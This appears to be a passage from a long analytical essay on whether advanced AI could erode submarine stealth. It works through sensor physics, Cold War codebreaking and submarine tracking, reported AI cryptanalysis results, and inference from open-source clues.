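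Engineers can cancel noise by subtracting the readings of two sensors, since a distant source of noise affects both equally. Li and colleagues cite a laboratory instrument that reduces shared noise by a factor of up to 10,000, but its sensors are two millimeters apart. The field of a submarine six kilometers away differs by only about one part in a million over that distance, so the subtraction would cancel the submarine's field as well. Sensors 100 meters apart would preserve about 5 percent of that field, but the waves near the two sensors would no longer match.

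Software might predict the magnetic noise from measurements of the waves and subtract it. This would be direct substitution if aircraft already collected those measurements. Nobody has shown publicly that this method can remove enough noise to reach six kilometers.

A defender can counter magnetic detection cheaply. Reducing the hull's magnetism to an eighth halves the detection range. Stefanick also points out that very sensitive magnetometers are easy to fool with decoys. Because a magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a decoy half as far from the sensor as the submarine needs only an eighth of the submarine's magnetic strength to produce the same signal.

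Submarines also create electric fields, mainly because their hulls contain different metals in contact with seawater. These fields are even less useful for search. Stefanick reports that natural noise hides them beyond some tens of meters, a range suited to mines.

### Quantum magnetometers in 2025 and 2026

Quantum magnetometers measure a magnetic field by its effect on atoms or on tiny defects in diamond. They can match the sensitivity of older instruments while using less space and power. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best atomic magnetometers can detect a few hundredths of a picotesla in about a second, and the best diamond ones about half a picotesla. Sturdier sensors that put diamond in optical fiber are less sensitive, at about 30 picoteslas.

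The team simulated networks of 72 to 288 magnetometers on the bed of a bay 24 meters deep. Sensors that measured both the strength and direction of the magnetic field performed more than three times as well as those that measured only its strength, so a sparser network of them could do the same job. But even the sparsest network, with sensors 400 meters apart, covered only about 12 square kilometers.

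The simulated target was much less magnetic than an SSBN. If the target were a thousand times as magnetic, sensors could be ten times as far apart, but covering a bastion of 3 million square kilometers would still take almost 190,000. Where the water is several kilometers deep, most submarines would be out of range of seabed sensors.

Recent trials show that the instruments work outside the laboratory. *Experimental demonstration of a diamond quantum vector magnetometer for deep-sea applications* describes a test of one on a crewed submersible about 1,300 meters down. The researchers could not completely remove interference from the submersible's electrical system. To measure the background, they switched off equipment and sat still on the seabed, whereas a vehicle hunting submarines has to keep moving with its equipment on.

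*Quantum Sensor Detects Shipwreck in ASCA-Funded Demonstration* (Australian Defence Magazine, December 2026) reported that a drone carrying a QuantX Labs quantum magnetometer detected a wreck off South Australia. The system uses AI to separate targets from noise. The trial is an advance in putting these sensors on small aircraft, but the wreck did not move and the team knew where it was. The magazine gives no detection range.

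Near the equator, the Earth's magnetic field runs almost parallel to the surface, which creates blind zones for conventional detectors. According to 19FortyFive, a team at a Chinese state aerospace company designed a rubidium magnetometer to remove these blind zones in places such as the South China Sea. The device would match the sensitivity of a system that NATO countries use, and would mainly help China find foreign submarines near its own bastion.

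Some claims about quantum magnetometers vastly exaggerate what they can detect. After American commandos rescued an airman in Iran in 2026, news reports said that the CIA had detected his heartbeat from a helicopter 40 miles away. Chávez and Yao (2026), in *Quantum’s Quietest Branch*, explain that measuring a heartbeat's magnetic field requires a sensor centimeters from the body, in a shielded room. Because the signal weakens with the cube of distance, moving the sensor from 10 centimeters to 40 miles away would weaken it about 260 million billion times. Chávez and Yao still consider quantum magnetometers ready for military use, including finding submarines and mines.

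CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* goes further and predicts that quantum sensors will gradually erode the survivability of submarines. Its evidence is mostly about trials and investment, not detection ranges. It also warns that background interference on moving steel hulls and fast jets overwhelms weak signals. It predicts that the near-term benefit will come from combining quantum sensors with conventional ones.

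### Waves and wakes seen by radar

A submarine near the surface creates a V-shaped pattern of waves called a Kelvin wake, as a ship does. The pattern weakens exponentially as the submarine goes deeper. At speed U and depth z, even the longest waves reach the surface at only about

e^(−gz/U²)

of the strength they would have if the submarine were just under the surface, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

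| Speed | Strength at the surface, 50 m deep | Strength at the surface, 100 m deep |
|---|---|---|
| 20 knots | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 knots | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 10 million billion |
| 5 knots | Less than 1 part in 10³² | Less than 1 part in 10⁶⁴ |

An SSBN on slow, deep patrol therefore has no Kelvin wake to detect, however good the radar or the analyst. EurAsian Times reports that researchers in Xi'an, China, modeled the wake's magnetic field and say it could reveal even the quietest submarines, but this method has the same limit. It might help against a fast submarine near the surface, whereas a submarine trying to be quiet usually moves slowly.

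A moving submarine also slightly raises the surface of the water above it. The height of this hump increases roughly with the square of the submarine's speed and decreases with about the cube of its depth. For a large SSBN moving at five knots, the hump would be about two millimeters high at a depth of 100 meters and a quarter of a millimeter high at 200 meters, among waves a meter high or more.

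*Internal waves* are harder to rule out. The sea usually has warmer, lighter water on top of colder, denser water. A submarine that disturbs the boundary makes waves that travel along it and can spread for kilometers. Their currents can reach the surface and change the small ripples there, leaving some patches rougher and others smoother. Radar can detect this pattern because it changes the echo, so the signal doesn't have to penetrate the water.

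American scientists studied this secretly during the Cold War. JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government, produced a two-volume study, *Generation and Airborne Detection of Internal Waves* (Munk, Callan and colleagues, 1969). Its supporting analyses covered each step from the waves behind a moving body to the scattering of radar from the sea surface. *A Review of NIDAR* (Skolnik, 1975), written for the US Naval Research Laboratory, assessed a radar method for detecting submerged submarines.

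Later experiments tested parts of the physics at sea. In September 1994, British and American researchers used a hillside radar to observe internal waves in Loch Linnhe, a sheltered inlet in Scotland, while a line of instruments measured the currents in the water so that the radar image could be compared with the water's actual motion. *Loch Linnhe `94* reports that they recorded both natural waves and those made by ships. But a surface ship in a sheltered inlet is a much easier target than a deep submarine in the open ocean.

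Clutter comes mainly from natural internal waves, along with ship wakes and wind. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which radar could identify the wake of a submerged body under suitable conditions. The chance of identifying it fell sharply when the body was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. He finds no evidence that a radar satellite could detect slow, deep SSBNs reliably with few false alarms. The method looks more useful to a defender, whose aircraft could watch for attack submarines moving quickly through shallow water.

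### Turbulence and temperature

The water behind a submarine is turbulent. If the sea is layered, the turbulence can spread upward for only a few hull widths, usually some tens of meters, before the weight of the denser water stops it. It then spreads sideways and can persist after the submarine has gone. A wake 200 meters down may therefore remain easy to detect at that depth but be invisible from above.

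A submarine's reactor warms the surrounding water only slightly. If a submarine moving at five knots released 100 megawatts of heat into a wake 30 meters across, the water would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree Celsius. The submarine can change the temperature more by mixing the water. Where water cools by 0.03 degrees with each meter of depth, water moved up 10 meters is 0.3 degrees colder than its surroundings. But currents and natural turbulence also mix water, so an unusual temperature alone is not enough to identify a submarine.

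The Soviet Union built equipment to follow these trails. According to GeoGarage (2017), a declassified CIA report from 1972 describes how submarines such as the K-147 tracked American submarines without sonar, using devices with no Western equivalents. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) reports that the CIA also had circumstantial evidence of an infrared wake detector on some Soviet aircraft. The CIA still judged that Soviet anti-submarine capabilities were far too weak to threaten the American fleet. Censors removed much of the 1972 report's section on detection, so the devices' ranges and false-alarm rates remain unknown.

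A lasting trail could greatly increase a searcher's effective sweep width. If a wake stayed detectable for three hours, a submarine moving at five knots would leave a trail 28 kilometers long. The trail would be about 18 kilometers wide on average to a searcher crossing it from a random direction, close to the 20-kilometer sweep width that Stefanick assumed for an attack submarine. But the searcher must also be at the right depth. If the wake is 30 meters thick and could be anywhere in a 300-meter layer, a searcher at one depth would cross it about a tenth as often. A string of sensors at ten depths would solve that problem with hardware, but the searcher would still have to distinguish the trail from natural turbulence.

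Submarines may also leave flakes of paint or traces of radioactivity. Researchers have tried to detect submarines by these traces and by heat, but emerging technology has not improved these methods much, according to CSIS's *non acoustic submarine detection*.

### Light and glowing plankton

Blue-green light travels farther through seawater than most other electromagnetic waves, but even in very clear water it loses about 3 percent of its strength per meter. A pulse from a satellite's laser weakens at this rate on the way down, and its reflection does so on the way back up. The light returning from an object 100 meters deep is about 0.25 percent of what would return without this loss, and each further 100 meters of depth reduces it by another factor of 400.

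A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the light a satellite could collect from a submerged submarine. Suppose a satellite 500 kilometers up sends down a one-joule light pulse that lands entirely on a perfectly white submarine, and collects the reflection with a one-square-meter telescope. It would receive about 8,000 photons if the submarine were 100 meters deep, 20 at 200 meters and 0.05 at 300 meters. A real submarine would return fewer, because its hull is dark and part of the pulse would miss it. More pulses or a larger telescope would help, but matching the 200-meter result at 300 meters would take 400 times as many pulses or 400 times the telescope area.

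Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need about 2,000 such pulses a second to hit a submarine ten meters wide three times in one pass overhead. Clouds would also interrupt the search, and they cover the Taiwan Strait, for example, 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time. Any object of similar size could cause a false contact.

A submarine can light up the water around it at night because some single-celled plankton flash when moving water disturbs them. Detecting this glow does not require a laser, so the light has to travel only upward. About 5 percent of it would reach the surface from a depth of 100 meters, and 0.01 percent from 300 meters. The signal also depends on how many of these organisms are near the submarine, and fish and breaking waves make them flash too. The glow could reveal a shallow submarine on a dark night, but a submarine can largely avoid this by staying deep.

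### Gravity and neutrinos

A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so its total mass hardly changes the local gravity. The remaining effect comes from the uneven distribution of weight inside the hull, such as heavy machinery near the bottom, and it falls with at least the cube of the distance. An 18,000-ton submarine whose center of gravity is half a meter below the center of the displaced water changes gravity one kilometer away by about one part in ten trillion. A one-meter rise in the tide above a seabed sensor changes gravity at the sensor by more than 300,000 times as much.

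Stefanick adds that gravity measurements from ships and aircraft usually cannot separate features within 1 to 10 kilometers of each other, and finds that they have no advantage over magnetic sensors. Gravity sensing is more useful for navigation, since a ship can compare its measurements with a map. In Australian Defence Magazine's *Q-CTRL demonstrates GPS-free quantum gravimetric navigation* (2026), the company Q-CTRL reports using quantum measurements of gravity to navigate a vessel without GPS.

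Reactors produce vast numbers of neutrinos, particles that pass through the ocean almost unimpeded, but nearly all of them pass through detectors too. A 1,000-ton detector 10 kilometers from a reactor running at 100 megawatts would catch less than one neutrino a day. A 3,000-megawatt power station 55 kilometers away would produce the same signal. Because the number of neutrinos per square meter falls with the square of the distance from the reactor, making the detector a hundred times larger would increase its range only tenfold. A submarine could also travel more than 200 kilometers while the detector counted for a day.

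### Could there be an undiscovered signature?

These limits apply to known signatures. A superintelligence might find another, and history offers some reason to take this seriously. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI could discover a rival's secret tricks in applied physics without stealing any plans. It also points out that major breakthroughs, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, came as a surprise. The Soviet wake trackers are a closer example, because the Soviet navy deployed a kind of sensor that its rivals had largely neglected.

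A new detection method can use known physics. *Remote Detection Optical Magnetometry* (2023) reviews ways to measure a magnetic field at a distance by shining a laser on atoms or molecules already present in the air, with an aircraft looking for a submarine as an example. The aircraft could take readings at several places, far from its own magnetic noise, and compare them. In the earlier example, an SSBN 300 meters down has a field of about 3,700 picoteslas at the surface, which is stronger than the estimated wave noise. If an aircraft could measure such fields just above the sea from a distance, quickly and accurately, it would not have to fly close to every place it searched, and the search would need far fewer flights.

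The case against an undiscovered signature starts from the few ways one object can affect another at a distance. Of the four known fundamental forces, the strong and weak nuclear forces act only over distances smaller than an atom, which leaves gravity and electromagnetism. Experiments show that any additional long-range force acting on ordinary matter must be much weaker than gravity. Particles can also travel from the submarine to the sensor, but water stops most particles from a reactor within meters, except neutrinos. The submarine can also disturb the water, which carries sound, waves, heat and chemicals.

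Physicists can therefore calculate limits without knowing what sensor someone might invent. For example, the SSBN's magnetic field 500 kilometers up would be at least 25,000 times too weak for the best atomic magnetometers to detect in one second. Because random noise averages out slowly, detecting the field would take at least about 20 years, even with no natural interference and a submarine that stayed still. A cleverer way of reading the same static field from orbit would not overcome this limit.

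The table gives the limits for a slow, deep SSBN, using the assumptions above.

| Signature | How it weakens | What the limits exclude | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | Cube of distance | Detection from orbit with an onboard magnetometer | Detection within a few kilometers, or by remote readings near the surface |
| Kelvin wake | Exponentially with depth | Detection at patrol speed | Detection of fast, shallow submarines |
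| Laser reflections | Exponentially with depth | Practical satellite search below about 300 m | Detection in clear, shallow water |
| Gravity | At least the cube of distance | Detection from kilometers away | Measurements very close to the hull |
| Neutrinos | Square of distance | Timely detection by any portable detector | Nothing useful for search |
| Turbulence, internal waves and chemical traces | Depends on the water | No general limit | Following trails, and radar detection in some conditions |

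The last row shows a gap in the argument from energy, which limits what a submarine emits but not effects that use energy from other sources. Plankton supply the light when they flash, the wind supplies the energy of ripples that a small disturbance can alter, and the radar supplies the energy of its pulse. To rule out such signatures, physicists would have to show that the submarine's effect is indistinguishable from natural ones, which requires measurements of the sea as well as the laws of physics.

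If a superintelligence found a useful new signature, it would most likely be in this group, perhaps as a faint pattern in radar images that satellites already collect. Intelligence would then substitute directly for new sensors, and a navy could look for such a pattern cheaply by comparing old images with its own submarines' patrol records. The United States and the Soviet Union both put much effort into radar detection but kept building SSBNs, which suggests that neither found a reliable method. This is weaker evidence against patterns that only modern computers could find.

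In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues examined whether future science would reveal SSBNs and concluded that the difficulty of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable." That is unlikely for signatures that fade within a few kilometers, unless the attacker can deploy enormous numbers of sensors. Covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take at least 3 million sensors with a range of one kilometer, or about 90,000 with a range of six. Extending the range of magnetic detection from one kilometer to six would require a system that could detect a field 216 times weaker.

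### A century of sensing research in a decade

Indirect substitution could change the sensors themselves. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class SSBNs went on its first patrol, sensing science would be 50 years ahead of where planners would otherwise expect it to be when that submarine retired. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast.

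The most specific example Pruet and colleagues give is superconductors. Present superconductors work only when very cold, so SQUIDs, which are very sensitive magnetometers, need bulky cooling equipment. They say that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Such a material could make these magnetometers practical on large numbers of drones or seabed stations.

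Removing the cooler would help mainly by letting a navy use more sensors. SQUIDs are already far more sensitive than they need to be, given the noise at sea, and removing the cooler would not reduce the magnetic noise from waves or strengthen the submarine's field. But if SQUIDs were cheap and light, a navy could put several on each drone and thousands of drones in the water, which would help it measure and subtract the noise.

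Pruet and colleagues also report deep disagreement about how much AI will speed up science. Some researchers fear that AI will prolong the use of flawed theories by helping scientists make accurate predictions from them. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues add that there are few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

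Pruet and colleagues note that recent progress in AI has favored problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as many in mathematics and science. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because an AI can test an idea and correct a mistake without waiting for laboratory experiments or measurements from a ship.

Research on undersea sensors is harder to speed up, because testing them requires boats, instruments and suitable weather. An AI that designed perfect experiments would need fewer trips to sea, and good simulations could replace some of those, but it would still need measurements taken at sea.

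### Testing and deploying a new sensor

Calibrating a sensor means learning what its readings look like with and without a submarine present, in different weather, seasons and places. A navy can use its own submarines as targets. Proving a low false-alarm rate takes longer. To be 95 percent confident that a sensor raises fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 readings, engineers need about 300,000 independent readings without a false alarm. If each reading takes ten minutes, one sensor would need almost six years to collect them, while 100 sensors would need three weeks but would cover only one season.

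An attacker also cannot freely test its sensors in an enemy bastion, and results from tests off its own coast may not apply to water with different currents, rocks and shipping.

Amdahl's law also limits the gain from faster invention. Suppose a new sensor normally takes six years to design, three to test at sea and three to manufacture in large numbers. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 12 years to 6.6. More ships and prototypes could shorten testing, and automated factories could shorten manufacturing, but the attacker would have to build all of these first.

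## The historical record of codebreaking, spying and inference

A new sensor takes years to build and test, but a broken code can reveal a submarine's location the same day. Codebreaking, spying and inference are where analytic ability has done the most to replace searching, though navies still needed ships and aircraft to act on what they learned.

### Reading U-boat signals

In the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) attacked convoys in groups. The first boat to sight a convoy reported it by radio, and headquarters directed the others to it. This took constant radio traffic, which the Germans encrypted with the Enigma machine. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading the Atlantic U-boats' messages regularly in June 1941, with help from codebooks and settings that the Royal Navy had captured that spring.

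At first the British used the messages mainly to steer convoys around waiting U-boats. U-boats sank about 280,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941, but only about 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. At the earlier rate, they would have sunk almost a million tons more over those six months. The historians Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, and Jürgen Rohwer also allowed for the growth of the U-boat fleet and estimated that codebreaking saved about 1.5 million tons, or at least 300 ships.

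Other changes in the same months make these estimates uncertain. Escorts began to accompany convoys all the way across the Atlantic, the US Navy joined in, and Britain moved many ships that had been sailing alone into convoys. In the autumn, Germany sent some U-boats to the Mediterranean.

In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of rotor positions to test by 26. Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for the next ten months. U-boats sank more than six million tons of shipping that year, but many of the victims were sailing without convoys off the American coast, so the codebreaking failure was only one cause. During the blackout, a team led by Rodger Winn estimated the U-boats' positions from radio direction-finding, sightings and messages in other German ciphers. Their estimates partly made up for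 the missing messages but were much less precise than decrypts.

The codebreakers began reading the messages again that December, using codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat, *U-559*. They also needed radio stations to intercept the messages and large electromechanical machines to test the four-rotor settings, of which the US Navy built about 120.

By early 1943 the Atlantic held so many U-boats that convoys could not avoid them all. In March, convoys HX 229 and SC 122 lost 22 ships between them, while the Allies sank one U-boat. In May the Allies sank about 40, and Germany withdrew its U-boats from the main convoy routes. The Allies were reading U-boat messages in both months, with some interruptions, so codebreaking alone can't explain the reversal. By May the Allies had more long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers to accompany convoys, spare escort groups,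 and radar that the U-boats could not detect.

With these forces, the Allies could also use decoded messages to attack. Germany had ten submarine tankers that refueled other U-boats at sea, and some decoded messages gave the time and place of a refueling. By the end of August 1943, the Allies had sunk seven of the ten, some with the help of these messages. British officers worried that too many attacks at remote meeting places would reveal that the Allies had broken the code.

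SSBNs offer codebreakers much less than U-boats did. A U-boat had to report its sightings and often had to meet a tanker, but an SSBN on patrol has no need to transmit or refuel. The largest estimated benefit of Allied codebreaking came from avoiding U-boats, which required no weapons and only a rough idea of where the U-boats were. An attacker trying to eliminate an SSBN fleet would have to find and destroy every boat.

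### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States combined secret intelligence with large numbers of sensors and submarines. The Soviet Yankee class of the late 1960s carried missiles with a range of only about 2,400 kilometers, so these submarines had to cross the open Atlantic to threaten American cities. In 1969 the American attack submarine *Lapon* followed one for 47 days. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) lists three conditions for this strategy: the Soviet boats stayed fairly noisy, their navy did not realize how often the Americans followed them, and they kept patrolling in open seas.

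The first clue to a submarine's position often came from SOSUS, the American network of seabed listening arrays. According to the Naval Submarine League, the station on Barbados made the network's first detection of a Soviet nuclear submarine in July 1962, as the boat passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. That is more than 6,000 kilometers from Barbados. Soviet propellers and machinery produced steady tones loud enough for the arrays to track across an ocean. Aircrews then used these positions to decide where to drop sonar buoys.

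*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the Navy combined this information with other sources. In 1970 the Navy opened a center at Rota in Spain to merge reports on Soviet ships, and by 1972 it had a worldwide network with further centers in Japan, London, Hawaii and Virginia. Analysts at these centers combined sonar contacts with satellite images, intercepted messages, radar emissions and the movements of merchant ships. In the 1980s, nothing had a higher priority for them than tracking Soviet SSBNs.

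Ford and Rosenberg report Vice Admiral Mike McConnell's account that the Navy eventually succeeded consistently, even against nuclear submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the late 1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually, knew whether each was in port or at sea, and had attack submarines following those at sea. If that is accurate, the United States came close to what an attacker would need, at least in peacetime. But these are officers' recollections of their own service's success, and the records needed to check them remain secret.

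Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, make the fullest scholarly case that such tracking worked. They argue that the United States had important and underrated success tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they use words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe American capabilities. The evidence that the United States invested heavily in tracking and often found its targets is much stronger than the evidence that it could have destroyed them all at once.

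This success relied on an enormous amount of hardware. Besides SOSUS, Ross lists ships towing long sonar arrays, satellites that intercepted signals, and the collection programs of the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The Navy also had 96 attack submarines, which Stefanick judges to have been vastly superior to Soviet SSBNs.

Secret intelligence could help the Navy decide where to send its attack submarines, but it could not make up for a shortage of them. The Soviet Union had about 60 SSBNs and usually kept roughly a dozen at sea. If each continuous trail took three attack submarines in rotation, following 12 SSBNs would occupy about 36, more than a third of the U.S. attack submarine fleet. If 40 SSBNs put to sea in a crisis, following them all for months would take about 120, more than the United States had.

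### Learning the enemy's plans

The same sources also showed the US Navy that the main wartime task of the Soviet navy, including its submarines, was to protect its SSBNs in their bastions. The US Navy had mistakenly assumed, in Jeremiah's words, that "everybody looks like me," and for decades had expected the Soviet fleet to attack Allied shipping in the Atlantic, as the U-boats had.

A few analysts had worked out much of this without spies. In 1968 Robert Herrick argued that Soviet naval strategy was essentially defensive. In the 1970s James McConnell and others at the Center for Naval Analyses studied Soviet military writings, exercises and shipbuilding, and concluded that the Soviet Union would keep its SSBNs in bastions as a reserve. Ford and Rosenberg report that most of the Navy did not accept this until the late 1970s, when intercepted signals and sources in the senior Soviet leadership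 confirmed it. American intelligence agencies agreed in November 1981.

So analysts using open sources had reached the right answer about a decade early, but commanders would not act on it without proof. Bradford Dismukes, in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, calls the long misreading of Soviet plans an intelligence failure and says it led naval planners to misdirect their efforts for about ten years. A government might be as reluctant to act on an AI system's inferences about an enemy's plans from public information, especially if a mistake could start a nuclear war.

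With the new understanding, the US Navy knew which seas to search and which forces it would meet there, but not where each submarine was each day. This understanding also depended on sources that could disappear. The best lasted about five years, until Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and others betrayed them. Another source was a recording device that American submarines had attached to a Soviet naval cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. It was useful for most of the 1970s, until a former NSA employee, Ronald Pelton, sold the secret to the Soviet Union in 1980.

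### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and the ring operated until the FBI arrested him in 1985. Soviet codebreakers could read much of the US Navy's traffic by using the keys with cipher machines like those North Korea had captured on the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968.

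These messages helped show Moscow how easily the Americans could find and follow its submarines. The Soviet navy made its new boats much quieter and kept more of its SSBNs in bastions, which removed all three conditions that had made trailing possible. According to an interview in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, Soviet leaders knew exactly what the US Navy intended to do, and the Walker ring probably gave them good naval intelligence.

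The spy ring was only one reason for these changes. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed submarine-launched missiles with a range of almost 8,000 kilometers, which could reach the United States from waters near home, so bastions would have made sense even without Walker's spying. The spying may have mattered more for quieting, since a navy has less reason to spend heavily on making its submarines quieter if it does not know that its enemy can hear them.

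The case is useful for the debate about AI because the spying helped the side that was hiding. A ring of four people, paid roughly a million dollars, weakened an advantage the United States had gained with arrays across two oceans and dozens of attack submarines. But the Soviet Union did not fix the problem quickly once it knew about it. Its much quieter attack submarines entered service only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, a decade or more after Walker began spying. Moving SSBNs closer to home was faster for boats that already had long-range missiles.

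### What a stolen secret can reveal

Secrets differ in how precisely they locate a submarine and how long they remain useful. The times in the table are rough, and a navy that learns of a leak can shorten all of them.

| Secret | What the attacker learns | How long it stays useful | What the attacker still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance schedule | Which boats can't go to sea | Months | Where the other boats are |
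| Sailing time | When and where to start following a boat | Hours | The boat's course after it dives |
| Patrol orders | Which region to search | Weeks | The boat's position in that region |
| Meeting place | One exact position at a set time | Until the meeting | The boat's position before and after |
| Communications plan | When and how the crew receives orders | Until the plan changes | The boat's position, if it does not transmit |
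| Reports on enemy submarines | Which of one's own boats the enemy can hear | Years | Whether an enemy is following a boat today |

Stolen patrol orders that narrow the search for an SSBN from ten million square kilometers of ocean to one million help as much as a tenfold increase in the searching fleet. Even then, the ten attack submarines in Stefanick's example would need about two months for a 95 percent chance of finding the SSBN, which is far too slow for a surprise attack.

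American and British SSBN captains choose their own courses within an assigned area, and their crews can receive orders by very low frequency radio without answering, so headquarters does not know their exact positions. Someone who read every message to such a submarine would learn its orders but not its exact position. Breaking into a navy's computers, one of the methods suggested for a superintelligence, would not reveal it either.

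Bastions may be more exposed to this kind of spying. The ships, aircraft and attack submarines protecting an SSBN must avoid attacking it by mistake, so their commanders need at least a rough idea of where it is. That information has to be written down or sent to someone, which gives an enemy a chance to steal it. SSBNs that hide alone in the open ocean do not need to share as much information about their location.

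### AI and cryptography in 2026

Two results from 2026 suggest that advanced AI could make codebreaking much more powerful. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

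The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. HAWK is a signature scheme, which proves who sent a message but does not hide its contents, so breaking it would help an attacker forge messages but not read them.

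The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. It is still completely impractical and very far from a way to read real messages. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

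In a second announcement, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

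The NSA responded to the discovery by urging operators of sensitive American government systems to speed up their move to the new standards (NSA, 2026). The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it affects algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The officer expects the threat to remain a national security matter rather than one involving ordinary criminals.

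These are the clearest recent examples of direct substitution. The models needed computers but no new sensors, and they found weaknesses that human experts had missed. A government that made such a discovery could secretly use it to read messages it was already intercepting. But the two companies found their weaknesses separately, so a rival with similar AI might soon make the same discovery and replace its codes.

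No public information shows whether AI could break the encryption that protects nuclear command messages. Neither company names the affected algorithms, and the NSA does not say which government systems use them. Nuclear forces also differ from the internet as a target, because a navy can load secret keys onto a submarine in port, whereas a browser has to set up a secure connection with a website it has never contacted.

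One kind of encryption, the *one-time pad*, is safe from any amount of analysis if used correctly. The sender and receiver share a random key at least as long as the message, use it once and then destroy it. Every message of the same length is equally consistent with the intercepted text, so even a superintelligence could learn nothing from that text about the contents except their length. In the 1940s, however, the Soviet Union used some pages of its pads twice, which allowed American codebreakers in the Venona project to read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

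Breaking an old code can also expose old messages, and NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to decode later. Years of old naval messages might reveal how long repairs take, which areas captains prefer and how a fleet behaves in a crisis. That information could narrow a search for a submarine if the navy kept the same habits, but it could not show where the submarine is today.

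### Inferring secrets from open information

An analyst may not need to break a code if public information reveals the answer. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to infer protected facts from unprotected ones, and they treat the answer as unknown. They divide secrets into two kinds. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet decided about a war plan. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick used in a weapon.

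Pruet and colleagues cite public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, as a technological secret that others later discovered independently. The British codebreaking agency GCHQ discovered it first and kept it secret for years before academics published it. An AI system might similarly work out how a rival quiets its submarines or processes its sonar data. That could help an attacker design a better detector, but it would not reveal any submarine's location.

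Submarine schedules are social secrets, and people have inferred them before. The Space Review describes how an analyst at the American center for studying satellite photographs used images alone to predict the launch of a new Typhoon, a very large Soviet SSBN. Analysts could not tell from the first two Typhoons how long one took to build. The third gave them a baseline for predicting later launches, and therefore how many attack submarines the US Navy would need to follow the new Typhoons.

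Sailors can give away patrol schedules too. In January 2025 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that crew members at Île Longue, the French SSBN base, had posted their runs publicly on the fitness app Strava. Several of them stopped posting for weeks and then started again, which suggested the dates of a patrol. Journalists found this without advanced AI, but an AI system could check millions of posts, photographs and shipping records for similar clues and combine them with satellite images of the port.

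Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told Pruet and colleagues that AI in enemy hands could be a massive risk "because we have patterns in the way we do operations." Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in an extreme case, AI might approximate what leaders said in private even if nothing leaked. This is plausible for decisions that follow from known interests and habits, but much less so for the course of a submarine whose captain has many equally good choices or picks one at random.

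Inference could therefore help most at the start of a patrol. An attacker that knew an SSBN would sail on Tuesday night could send an attack submarine to wait outside the port, instead of keeping one there all year. If each SSBN sailed four times a year and a correct prediction shortened the wait to a week, the attacker would need a submarine outside the port for four weeks a year per SSBN. The attack submarine would still have to get close to a defended base and follow the SSBN without losing it.

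### How defenders can respond

Radio silence is the simplest response, and it interferes little with an SSBN's mission. The U-boats could not use it without giving up their group tactics. Silence also protects against direction-finding, which can locate a transmitter even if nobody can read the message. Mobile launchers are harder to silence because their crews must coordinate with escorts, fuel trucks and guards, though they can use landlines or couriers for some of this.

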